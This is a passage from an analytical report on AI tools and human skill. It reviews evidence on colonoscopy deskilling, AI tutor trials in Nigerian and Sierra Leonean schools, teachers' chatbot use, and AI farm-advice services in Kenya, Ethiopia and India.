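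The programmers also had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible. But staff in busy clinics face similar pressure.

In the experiment's first pilot, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. About 25% did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check compliance. The same problem could affect any removal test, so researchers testing health workers who carry phones would need to monitor them too.

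### Experienced doctors in Poland

Pupils and new programmers mostly risk never learning a skill. The main evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Doctors remove growths called adenomas because they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

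The software in these studies analyses the camera's video and marks possible growths on the screen. It isn't a language model and doesn't give advice. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with colonoscopies on days when it was off during three months afterwards.

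The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

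The missed growths may have been mostly small ones. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. But advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study could have missed a large change in how often doctors found them.

The doctors were still using the AI on other days, so the study doesn't show what happens after a clinic stops using it. Their situation was closer to that of a health worker whose assistant works only when there is a network connection.

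### Was the AI to blame?

All four clinics adopted the AI, so the study has no comparison group. It measures how the doctors' performance changed, but other things changed at the same time, so the result may not reflect a change in their skill.

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways. For more than a third of all patients, the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination.

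The fall in the adenoma detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the researchers argue that this should have raised the rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment grouped patients only as under 60 or 60 and older, so it may have missed part of the effect of age.

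Even with the AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had any AI. This is puzzling because an earlier trial had found that the software raised detection by about 20%. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive and the software only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They point out that if it is right, trials comparing examinations with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group are doing worse than they used to.

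A few doctors account for much of the fall. The rate for the five women doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. There's no obvious reason for AI to affect women more. These five started with an unusually high rate, and unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the clinics that started with the highest rates.

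Some doctors who accepted the finding objected to calling it a loss of skill. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable tool may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other tasks, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

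In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better studies to find out whether the effect is real. That seems right, since a fall of six points is large enough to take seriously, but the change in patients could explain much of it.

### Attempts to find it again

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

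| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, but the difference nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed across the phases.

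This is reassuring, but the study could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had been practising for an average of 17 months longer by the last phase, so they might have been expected to improve. Without a comparison group, a flat result could hide skill they failed to acquire. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

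Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, counts against this explanation. A single Japanese centre put AI in half its examination rooms for three years, and detection without AI didn't decline. If switching were enough to make doctors worse, a decline should probably have shown up there, unless three years of extra experience hid it.

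A clinic could also keep a good detection rate while missing more serious disease. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a response to the Japanese study, points out that doctors there found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. This finding concerns performance with AI rather than lost skill.

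Reviews of the research are similarly cautious. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, José Daniel Sánchez treats before-and-after comparisons like the Polish one as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and concludes that existing evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

American veterans' hospitals could provide a much better test. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomized rollout in which 42 hospitals received the software and 97 did not. Detection rose at the hospitals with AI, but this was measured while doctors had the software's help. If those hospitals switched it off for a few weeks, researchers could compare 269 doctors who were used to it with 547 who had worked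 without it.

### How fast does skill come back?

None of these studies measured how fast a lost skill returns. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted for hours or days. Pedersen and colleagues compared two countries and guessed that lost skill returns after doctors stop using AI. They reported one average for the whole period after removal, so a drop that lasted only for each doctor's first few examinations might not have shown up.

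Greengrass's prediction that people relearn a lost skill quickly therefore remains untested. The harm may last for people who are still learning. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework showed a lasting disadvantage.

The speed of recovery matters a lot for planning. If health workers regain their old skill after a month without the assistant, they would still perform at their worst during a two-day power cut, but if the supplier withdrew the service for good, their work would suffer for only a month. If recovery takes two years, or if most of the staff never had the skill, the ministry needs a training programme ready before it loses the assistant. Researchers could measure the speed of recovery by testing the same people on their first day without the assistant, then after a week, a month and six months.

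### Where there is less help to begin with

None of these experiments took place in a village school or a rural clinic. Sánchez found no eligible studies from Latin America, where he says health systems usually import AI tools without testing them locally. The results from Turkey and from the programmers are probably more relevant to low-resource settings than the Polish ones, because many users there are still learning and will be using language models. A new community health worker, for example, is more like a pupil who asks for the answer than a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies.

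But the people without AI in these experiments had good conditions for learning. The Turkish pupils had textbooks and had already covered the material with a teacher. Liu and colleagues showed participants the correct solution whenever they got a practice problem wrong, and the programmers could see when their code failed. A health worker in a remote clinic often gets no such feedback, so the same assistant could harm skill less there than in a Turkish classroom, and might even improve it if the alternative is no teaching.

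However, the harm could be worse where there is little supervision. In the fraction experiment, most people who had the assistant mainly asked it for answers, and a good teacher or senior clinician might notice this and step in. A guarded version like GPT Tutor also works only if people keep using it. A pupil with a phone can enter the same equation into an ordinary chatbot, and a teacher with sixty pupils is unlikely to notice.

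Assistants in low-resource settings already stop working fairly often, so researchers could study how staff perform without them and not have to take a working assistant away from a patient. A clinic could save the notes that staff write during power and network failures, and doctors could compare them with notes from clinics that never had the assistant and were cut off on the same days. Outages aren't perfectly random, since a storm that brings down the network may also keep healthier patients at home, but comparing clinics hit by the same storm would deal with much of that problem.

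## Nigeria and Sierra Leone: AI tutors in secondary schools

In two trials in West African secondary schools, pupils who had used AI outscored those who hadn't. In both trials, pupils worked in pairs at a shared computer while a teacher ran the session. In the Turkish experiment, by contrast, even pupils whose assistant withheld answers did no better on the final test than pupils without AI.

### English after school in Edo State

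A World Bank team ran the first trial in June and July 2024 at nine public schools in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). The team picked schools with computer labs and invited first-year senior secondary pupils, who are typically 15. About half signed up. The team gave places to 657 of them by lottery, and the other 671 carried on with their normal schooling.

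Twice a week for six weeks, the pupils with places could stay after school for 90 minutes. They used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The teacher gave them an opening prompt on a topic from the English syllabus. The prompt told Copilot to act as a tutor rather than just supply answers. The pupils then worked in pairs, asking questions and doing exercises while the teacher walked around and kept them on task. At the end they discussed what they had learned.

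Afterwards both groups took a multiple-choice test with pencil and paper, as well as their usual school exam in English. The effects of being offered a place were:

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.24 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 |
| Whole test | 0.31 |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 |

De Simone and colleagues lead with the 0.31 SD result for the whole test, but the English result is a better guide to what the programme achieved. The whole test also covered knowledge of AI, and pupils who spend six weeks using a chatbot will naturally know more about AI than pupils who don't.

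The exam result is more impressive because the schools set the exam themselves and it covered the whole year's work. *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a World Bank blog post by members of the team, suggests that pupils may have used their new AI skills to study other topics on their own. A simpler explanation is that extra English practice helps with any English exam.

On average, pupils attended 72% of the sessions, or about 13 hours. Flooding, teachers' strikes and after-school jobs kept some away. The estimated gain per day attended was about 0.03 SD, but this is mostly the overall effect divided by the number of days. The team's claim that the benefit didn't taper off as attendance rose relies on comparing pupils who came often with pupils who came less, and the two groups probably differed in other ways.

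Only 64% of pupils with places and 50% of those without took the final test. De Simone and colleagues estimated how far this uneven dropout could have distorted the results, and still found an effect on English of 0.20 to 0.24 standard deviations.

A bigger worry is that much of the gain came from one school, Idia College, which had about a third of the pupils. Without it, the effect on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, and the confidence interval includes zero. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less certain and wouldn't usually halve it. Pupils at Idia College probably gained much more than those elsewhere, and the paper doesn't explain why.

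### Maths with Gemini in Port Loko

The second trial took place in Port Loko, a district of Sierra Leone, between October and December 2025. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the education technology organization Fab AI, reports on this trial, which covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms had only ordinary lessons.

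The pupils used Guided Learning, a feature Google designed to respond with questions and small steps. In a lesson on ratios, for example, the teacher would first explain the aim and check what the class already knew. She would have written an opening prompt for pupils to type, giving their grade and country, and put half-finished questions on the board to help them continue the conversation. One pupil in each pair would type while the other took notes and helped to think, and they would swap roles in the next lesson. The teacher would go around helping pairs who were stuck. Then the class would discuss what they had found, and she would sum up.

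Pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher on the final maths test (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). The interval is wide, and its lower end is close to zero. The estimate adjusts for pupils' starting scores. Without that adjustment, it is 0.216 SD and not clearly different from zero. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classrooms happened to start slightly behind.

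The average combines very different results for the two grades. In grade 8 (32 classrooms) the effect was about +0.35 SD, but in grade 7 (16 classrooms) it was −0.08 SD, so the younger pupils did slightly worse with Gemini. Sixteen classrooms are too few to establish that Gemini harmed them, but there is no sign that it helped. Google and Fab AI give this result in an appendix and don't discuss it.

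One possible reason is that grade 8 covers the same topics as grade 7 in more depth, so the older pupils were partly revising while the younger ones were learning some of the material for the first time. An assistant that asks guiding questions may work better for people who already know part of the answer.

### Few requests for answers

Google recorded all 113,344 messages between the pupils and Gemini, and used another of its models to classify them. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5.0% of conversations, weighted by length. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76.4% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2.1%.

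Answer-seeking also fell from 25% in the first week to 6% in the last. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) takes this as proof that pupils wanted to understand how to reach the answers. Perhaps they did, but they may also have learned that asking Gemini for the answer didn't work.

Pupils had little opportunity to use Gemini as a shortcut, because Google had restricted their accounts to Guided Learning, their teachers had written the opening prompts, and an adult was usually nearby. The figures are therefore good evidence that a school can get pupils to work through maths problems with an assistant, but poor evidence of what the same pupils would do at home with an ordinary chatbot. In the American fraction experiment, where the assistant would give answers on request, most people mainly asked for answers.

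The messages can't show which pupils learned from them either. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual test scores.

### Pupils who start behind

In both trials, pupils who were already doing well gained the most. In Port Loko, the effect rose by 0.195 SD for each SD by which a pupil's starting maths score was higher (confidence interval 0.074 to 0.315). In Edo, it rose by 0.151 SD for each SD on an earlier school exam. The researchers' models imply these effects:

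| Pupil's starting score | Edo, whole test | Port Loko, maths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 SD above average | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Weak pupils in Port Loko therefore gained almost nothing from about 15 hours with Gemini, while strong pupils gained a lot. Two pupils who began 2 SD apart finished about 0.76 SD apart on average in the Gemini classrooms, compared with about 0.37 SD in the ordinary classrooms. The gap shrank in both, as gaps between extreme scores tend to, but it ended about twice as wide with Gemini.

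Better-off pupils also gained more in Edo. De Simone and colleagues suggest that poorer pupils may have needed time to get used to the technology, since for many this was one of their first experiences with a computer.

Girls in Edo seem to have gained much more than boys, for whom the estimated effect was about zero. But over three-quarters of the pupils were girls, and according to the paper, the result may mostly reflect one girls-only school that had been doing badly. The World Bank says in its blog post that the programme benefited all students, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate for boys.

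Teachers in Port Loko mostly blamed weak reading. Eleven of them described pupils who couldn't read Gemini's replies or who miscopied questions from the board, and some said the replies were too long. The test scores don't support this explanation, though it is plausible. Pupils who read better at the start didn't gain more from Gemini, and those at the lowest reading level gained about as much as the rest. This may be because good readers read the replies aloud to their partners.

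Working in pairs may have disadvantaged weaker pupils in another way. Nine teachers said they paired strong pupils with weak ones. The strong pupil might explain each step, which would help both, or might answer Gemini's questions while the weak one watched. Researchers could test this by randomly varying who sits with whom.

The average effect on weak pupils was still slightly positive, so these results are not a reason to keep them away from AI tutors. But a ministry that wants to help the pupils who are furthest behind has little reason to expect this design to do it. Google and Fab AI say they want to help those pupils most, and that better models alone won't achieve this.

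### Is this capability building?

Capability building in pupils requires a positive skill effect, and both trials come close to measuring one.

| | Edo | Port Loko |
|---|---|---|
| Final test taken without AI | Yes, with pencil and paper | Almost certainly |
| What the comparison group received | Normal schooling, with no extra sessions | Ordinary maths lessons |
| Who ran the trial | World Bank staff, with local teachers and monitors | Google and Fab AI, with the charity EducAid |
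| Who paid | Mastercard Foundation | Google.org and the Gates Foundation |
| Last test | Within a day of the final session | Within days of the final lesson |

Google and Fab AI do not state that pupils took the final test without Gemini, but nothing suggests that the Gemini classrooms were allowed to use it. A separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the test, and both groups took the same one. If the Gemini classrooms had been allowed to use Gemini, the results would not show how much pupils had learned.

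The comparison in Edo is less fair, because pupils with places got about 13 more hours of English with a teacher present. Some of them might have gained as much from 13 hours with a textbook. In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, team members write that they can't isolate the chatbot's effect, but they believe it played a central role because after-school tutoring for secondary pupils usually achieves much less. This is reasonable, but a third group with teachers and no computers would have settled the question.

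Port Loko avoids most of this problem because Gemini replaced half of the ordinary lessons. But some classrooms used it for more than twice the 12 hours requested. Four maths periods a week come to only about 24 hours over eight weeks, so these classrooms may also have used it outside normal maths lessons. On the other hand, one teacher of an ordinary class said he gave his pupils extra lessons so they wouldn't fall behind. It's hard to say which group had more maths overall.

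Teachers may also have made the effect look smaller than it was. Many taught both kinds of class, and all had the same training, including how to plan a lesson in four steps. If they used better explanations from Gemini in their ordinary lessons, the comparison group would have benefited too.

Neither trial has published results from a later test. According to the AEA RCT Registry, data collection in Port Loko ended on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lessons. The trials therefore show that pupils could do more alone at the end of term, but not whether they still could the following term.

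Both organizations were evaluating their own work, and Google also has a product to promote. Registering the Port Loko trial in advance and hiring an outside company to set and score the tests were good safeguards. But Google and Fab AI haven't released their data, so nobody else can check the analysis. The World Bank released its data and code in the *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), and another team at the World Bank ran the code and got the same results. That rules out mistakes in the calculations, but not problems such as the uneven dropout.

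The trials provide less evidence about whether schools could run these lessons themselves. In Port Loko, a staff member at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems, but nine teachers still complained about the internet or the power supply. Google also replaced the model with a newer one six weeks into the trial. The new model was probably better, but the schools had no control over the change.

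### Years of learning

Both teams convert their results into years of schooling, which produces figures that are easy to remember but very misleading. De Simone and colleagues say pupils gained the equivalent of 1.5 years of ordinary schooling in English and 2 years on the whole test. Google and Fab AI put the gain in Port Loko at 1.2 to 1.7 years.

To get them, researchers divide the effect by the amount that a typical pupil in a poorer country improves in a year. Google's figures imply that this amount is between about 0.15 and 0.21 SD:

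0.258 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.2 years, and 0.258 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.7 years.

Converting a test-score gain into terms of learning makes it look larger when pupils normally learn little. In Port Loko, pupils in the ordinary classrooms improved by only 0.007 SD during the trial, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.317 SD more, which is 45 times the ordinary gain. The conversion would therefore imply that they had learned an extra 45 terms of maths, which is implausible.

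The tests also differ. The estimate of a year's typical progress comes from other pupils taking other tests, often broad ones. The test in Edo concentrated on what the sessions had covered, and six weeks of lessons can raise scores on that material much faster than they raise general English. The 2-year figure is an even weaker comparison because it counts questions about AI that a normal year of school doesn't prepare pupils for.

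Ghahramani goes further, saying that pupils in classrooms that met the 12-hour target gained 1.8 to 2.5 years of learning. This figure comes from an estimate of 0.380 SD for completing 12 hours, which attributes the whole effect to pupils who reached the target. A pupil who spent 11 hours with Gemini presumably learned something too, so 0.380 SD is probably too high.

De Simone and colleagues cite a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries in which the median effect on test scores was 0.10 SD. Effects of 0.24 and 0.26 SD are large by that standard, especially for programmes that lasted six to eight weeks and, in Edo, cost about $48 per pupil.

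### Longer and newer trials

De Simone and colleagues also predict that a full school year of the Edo programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. This assumes that pupils would gain as much from later sessions as from earlier ones. Even a gain of 1.2 SD would move an average pupil ahead of 88% of the comparison group.

Evidence from longer use shows much smaller gains. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach rather than give answers, during daily remedial maths sessions. The paper puts the gain at 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. This makes a gain of more than 1 SD in a year very hard to believe, although an AI tutor could add more in Port Loko because American pupils may have had better teaching to begin with.

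AI tutors also help only the pupils who use them. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two American trials in which nearly half the children given an AI reading platform to use on their own never used it, despite having time set aside. Human tutors who encouraged the children raised weekly use by only one to four minutes. In Port Loko, where the teacher made Gemini part of the lesson, 69% of pupils reached 12 hours of use. The teacher's role may be the most important thing for other programmes to copy.

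Few other trials come from poorer countries. De Simone and colleagues cite an earlier one in Ghana, where pupils who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 SD. Google and Fab AI are running more trials of Guided Learning. One, registered as *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), covers about 100 maths classrooms at seven schools in India. It will also measure how well pupils judge and direct their own learning, which affects whether they can later study alone. The AEA RCT Registry lists another Indian trial, in science, that runs until February 2027.

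The published results from Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana are all positive on average, but they may overstate the benefits because teams whose pilots achieve nothing have less reason to write them up. The result closest to null so far is the one for grade 7 in Port Loko.

The wider research is more mixed. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that pupils generally did better while they had AI, but that effects were mixed when researchers tested them without it. It included only 20 studies with strong evidence about cause and effect. That number had risen to 52 by the November 2026 update.

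### Teachers as users

Teachers used the assistants too, and some may have learned as much as their pupils. After the Port Loko trial, Google and Fab AI held four focus groups with four or five teachers each. Twelve teachers said that Gemini had taught them something. One said he had always told pupils to "put a zero" in an empty column, and now knew that the zero was called a "placeholder."

Other teachers described something closer to reliance. One, who had struggled to write lesson notes, used Gemini to prepare them almost every day. Another looked up subjects he didn't teach, and said colleagues who didn't know about the AI now told him he knew everything. A third said, "Gemini now is my friend. I rely on this particular one."

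Each of these teachers may be giving better lessons. The teacher who learned a new word can now use it without Gemini, but it is unclear whether the one who gets daily help with his notes is learning to write them himself. The alternative was often no help. One teacher recalled borrowing textbooks from a friend who soon wanted them back.

A larger study, *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025), analysed 40,350 messages that 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. They could ask it anything about their work. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, with instructions to give simple answers suited to schools with few resources.

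Teachers mostly used it as a reference book. About 69% of their conversations were requests for facts or explanations of concepts, 11% were about planning lessons or assessing pupils, and 5% were about writing. Only 2% concerned professional development or managing a class. Looking up a fact needn't weaken skill, and a teacher who checks how photosynthesis works before a lesson may well remember it. Asking for a finished lesson plan is more likely to replace work she would have learned from, but teachers did this much less often.

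The chatbot suited teachers with poor connections because loading a typical web page used about 3,100 times as much data as one chatbot reply. In 2024, a thousand replies cost $0.30, including the model fee, while loading a thousand web pages cost $2.41 in data charges. Only about 2% of the search results for teachers' questions came from Sierra Leonean sites.

The chatbot's answers also seem to have been fairly accurate. Björkegren and colleagues asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate chatbot replies and web pages without knowing which was which. The raters found inaccurate information in 10% of the replies and 31% of the web pages. Many of the web pages were poor answers to the question, but a search gives a teacher several sources to compare, while the chatbot gives her only one. Of the teachers surveyed, 72% said they sometimes chose the chatbot over a search because they trusted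 it more.

Most teachers showed little sign of coming to depend on the AI assistant. The median teacher sent about three messages a month. Around 70% used it in their first month, but only about 25% were still active in the seventeenth. Some may have stopped because they had learned what they needed, and others because the answers weren't useful. The most active tenth of users sent at least 21 messages a month and would be the group to study for signs of reliance.

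Björkegren and colleagues didn't test whether teachers knew more or taught better afterwards. When Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered the Port Loko trial in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, they planned to test the teachers' maths as well as the pupils' at the start and end, but the published report gives no results for the teachers. A clean comparison would have been difficult because many of them taught both kinds of classroom, but their scores would at least show whether the teachers who said they had learned from Gemini had become better at maths.

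## Kenya, Ethiopia and India: AI advice for smallholder farmers

Dependence on AI is harder to recognize in farming than in schools or clinics. A pupil uses an AI tutor to learn maths, but a farmer whose maize is dying mainly wants to save the crop. If she asks the same question the next year, she may have learned nothing the first time, or she may be checking whether this year is different.

Smallholders, who typically farm less than two hectares, get little professional advice. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that India's 200,000 public extension agents reach only 10% of farm households, and that Kenya has about one agent for every 5,000 farmers. Government officers are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. Shops that sell seed and pesticide give farmers some advice, but they profit from what they recommend.

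AI services have begun to offer an alternative. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes farmers with basic smartphones getting advice in their own languages on crops, pests, weather, markets and government support. One of the best documented services is FarmerChat, which the non-profit Digital Green runs in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Cserep's *AI for agriculture* (2026) reports that FarmerChat had more than a million downloads and had received over 10 million questions by March 2026.

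### From question to answer

FarmerChat shares a basic design with four other services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) explains this design through an invented bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones one of the services when the rains are late and asks in Swahili when to plant.

1. Speech recognition software turns her recording into Swahili text.
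2. Translation software turns the text into English.
3. The system classifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and requests the forecast from an outside provider.
4. A language model finds planting calendars and advice for Kenyan beans in a store of vetted documents.
5. The model writes an answer based on the forecast and those documents.
6. Other software translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud.

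A farmer who asks FarmerChat a question aloud hears the answer five to eight seconds later. She can also type a question or send a photo of a sick plant.

Steps 4 and 5, known as retrieval-augmented generation, give the service's staff some control over what the model draws on, though it can still pick the wrong document or add something false. The translation steps are there because Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) found, in *Farmer.Chat*, that an early version gave worse answers when the model worked directly in the farmer's language.

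Even when a system relies on vetted documents, translation errors can also lead it to search them for the wrong thing. Collis and colleagues report that one system searched for mosquitoes in response to the spoken Hindi word for mushroom, and that translation software sometimes mistakes paddy for money.

In 2024 FarmerChat failed to answer about a quarter of questions, and in two-thirds of those cases its documents lacked the information. Giving no answer is safer than inventing one, but it leaves the farmer without help.

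### Who writes and checks the advice

Local expertise enters these services mainly through the people who choose and check their source material. Most of the five services used dozens of sources, such as manuals from Kenya's agricultural research organization, and some used more than a hundred. Staff had to find each source, sometimes negotiate permission to use it, and read it for errors. FarmerChat's material for Kenyan dairy farmers included training manuals, posters about cattle housing and a table of banned products.

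Digital Green also asks experts to correct the AI's answers to real questions from farmers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of four reviewers, based mainly in Bihar, with backgrounds in extension, charity work and farmer training. A reviewer marks mistakes, adds details such as a locally approved pesticide or the right planting date, and writes a better answer. Two reviewers independently score a fifth of the answers. They agree over 90% of the time about doses, but less often about whether to use organic or chemical methods, which good farmers also disagree about.

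Four people is a small team for such a popular service, and their knowledge of Bihar doesn't always apply elsewhere. Western Kenya has different rice pests and different pesticide rules, so it needs its own experts. Reviewers have checked more than 25,000 answers across the four countries.

Digital Green has started fine-tuning models, or training them further, on these corrected answers. On questions from Bihar, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini nearly doubled the share of the experts' facts that appeared in its answers, from 26% to 50%, but the answers still left out half of what the experts thought a farmer should hear. The small model also cost 85% less to use than GPT-4. OpenAI's models wrote some of the fine-tuning material, on crops that the experts had barely covered.

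Fine-tuning makes it harder for local officials to control the advice. If Kenya bans a pesticide, an official can find the document that recommends it and ask Digital Green to remove that document. But if the model learned the recommendation in training, somebody has to retrain it or add a separate check. Digital Green has, however, published nearly 12,000 of the corrected answers, and anyone can use them to train another company's model. This makes the experts' work less dependent on OpenAI, which owns the current model.

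### What users report

In July and August 2025, a survey company phoned 450 Kenyans who had used FarmerChat at least once that year. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) reports that 96% thought their farming had improved because of the app, and 70% had applied its advice in the past month.

People tend to be polite about a free service, so the company also tried a stricter check. Interviewers, who could see each farmer's last three questions but not the app's replies, asked farmers whether they remembered the questions and what they had done about them. Analysts then compared their answers with the logged replies. Two-thirds of the farmers said they had acted on a reply, and about half of all those surveyed described something that at least partly matched the advice.

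This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, but it relies on farmers' own accounts of what they did, and the survey has no comparison group. One man said his bean harvest doubled from one sack to two after he added manure and checked the soil's acidity. The advice may well have helped, but if the rains were good that season, his neighbours may have doubled their harvests without it. Farmers who did what the app advised may also have been planning to do it anyway.

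The people in the survey weren't typical smallholders either. Half had a university or similar education, and 72% were men. About 61% said that most or all of the advice was new to them, but no one tested what they knew without their phones, so the survey doesn't show whether they remembered it.

Some farmers understand the advice but can't use it. Pethe describes a Kenyan farmer who learns from an app that armyworm is eating her maize but can't afford the spray it recommends. Collis and colleagues cite a survey of over 800 users of the five services, in which half of those who hadn't applied the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies.

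### Learning alone or with neighbours

*Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2026) describes FarmerChat's teaching as mostly individual and one-way. Namita Singh also led the 2024 paper on building FarmerChat, so this criticism comes partly from inside Digital Green.

High and colleagues classify farm advice by where learning happens and who decides its content. Learning can happen in one person's head, between people who know each other, or in a wider group. Experts can decide what to teach, farmers can decide what they need, or both can work it out together. High and colleagues classify FarmerChat as mainly individual and expert-led. Farmers can rate its answers, but few do.

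Digital Green's earlier work was much more social. It filmed local farmers demonstrating a technique, and extension agents showed the videos to groups in nearby villages. Viewers could see that someone like them had made the technique work, and then argue about it together. Pethe reports that this approach cost about $3.50 for each farmer who changed a practice, compared with about $35 for ordinary extension.

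Group discussion matters because farming advice depends so much on the place. An app may recommend a bean variety that suits the district as a whole, while a neighbour remembers that it rotted in the wet soil by the river. In a group, everyone hears this objection, but farmers who each ask the app alone may all plant the variety and discover the problem separately.

In the Kenyan survey, 79% of farmers had shared FarmerChat's advice in the past month, and about a third of those had shared it with more than ten people. Some lead farmers, who advise their neighbours, said they tried the advice on their own land before recommending it. Testing the advice is a good way to learn, and it gives the neighbours better evidence than the app's advice alone. But one man in the survey was pleased that he no longer needed to ask other people about farming. If many farmers feel the same way, they may have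 fewer conversations in which they could correct the app's advice or learn things it doesn't cover.

Individual advice has advantages too. Users told Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues that they asked the app things they would have hesitated to ask a person. Individual advice can also help women who have no time for group meetings or aren't welcome at them. Digital Green is trying to restore some of the social learning through community videos inside the app and village groups where farmers can discuss the app's advice.

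### Straight to farmers or through agents

A service can advise farmers directly, advise the extension agents who visit them, or do both. Direct advice can reach the many households that never see an agent, but only if they have a phone and can understand the answer. Agents can help only the farmers they have time to meet, but they can look at the field, notice when the app has answered the wrong question, and explain the answer to groups that include people without phones.

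Two completed trials and two current ones bear on the choice.

| Place | Participants | What farmers or agents received | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh, India | 1,760 households in 160 villages | Advice through agents, by self-service, or both | None mentioned |
| Odisha, India | 13,675 rice farmers | Access to a digital advice service | None mentioned |
| Nakuru, Kenya | 3,000 farmers in 600 villages | FarmerChat on farmers' phones, a video, or both | Yes |
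| Oromia, Ethiopia | 2,600 households in 317 villages | FarmerChat for agents, or for agents and farmers | Yes |

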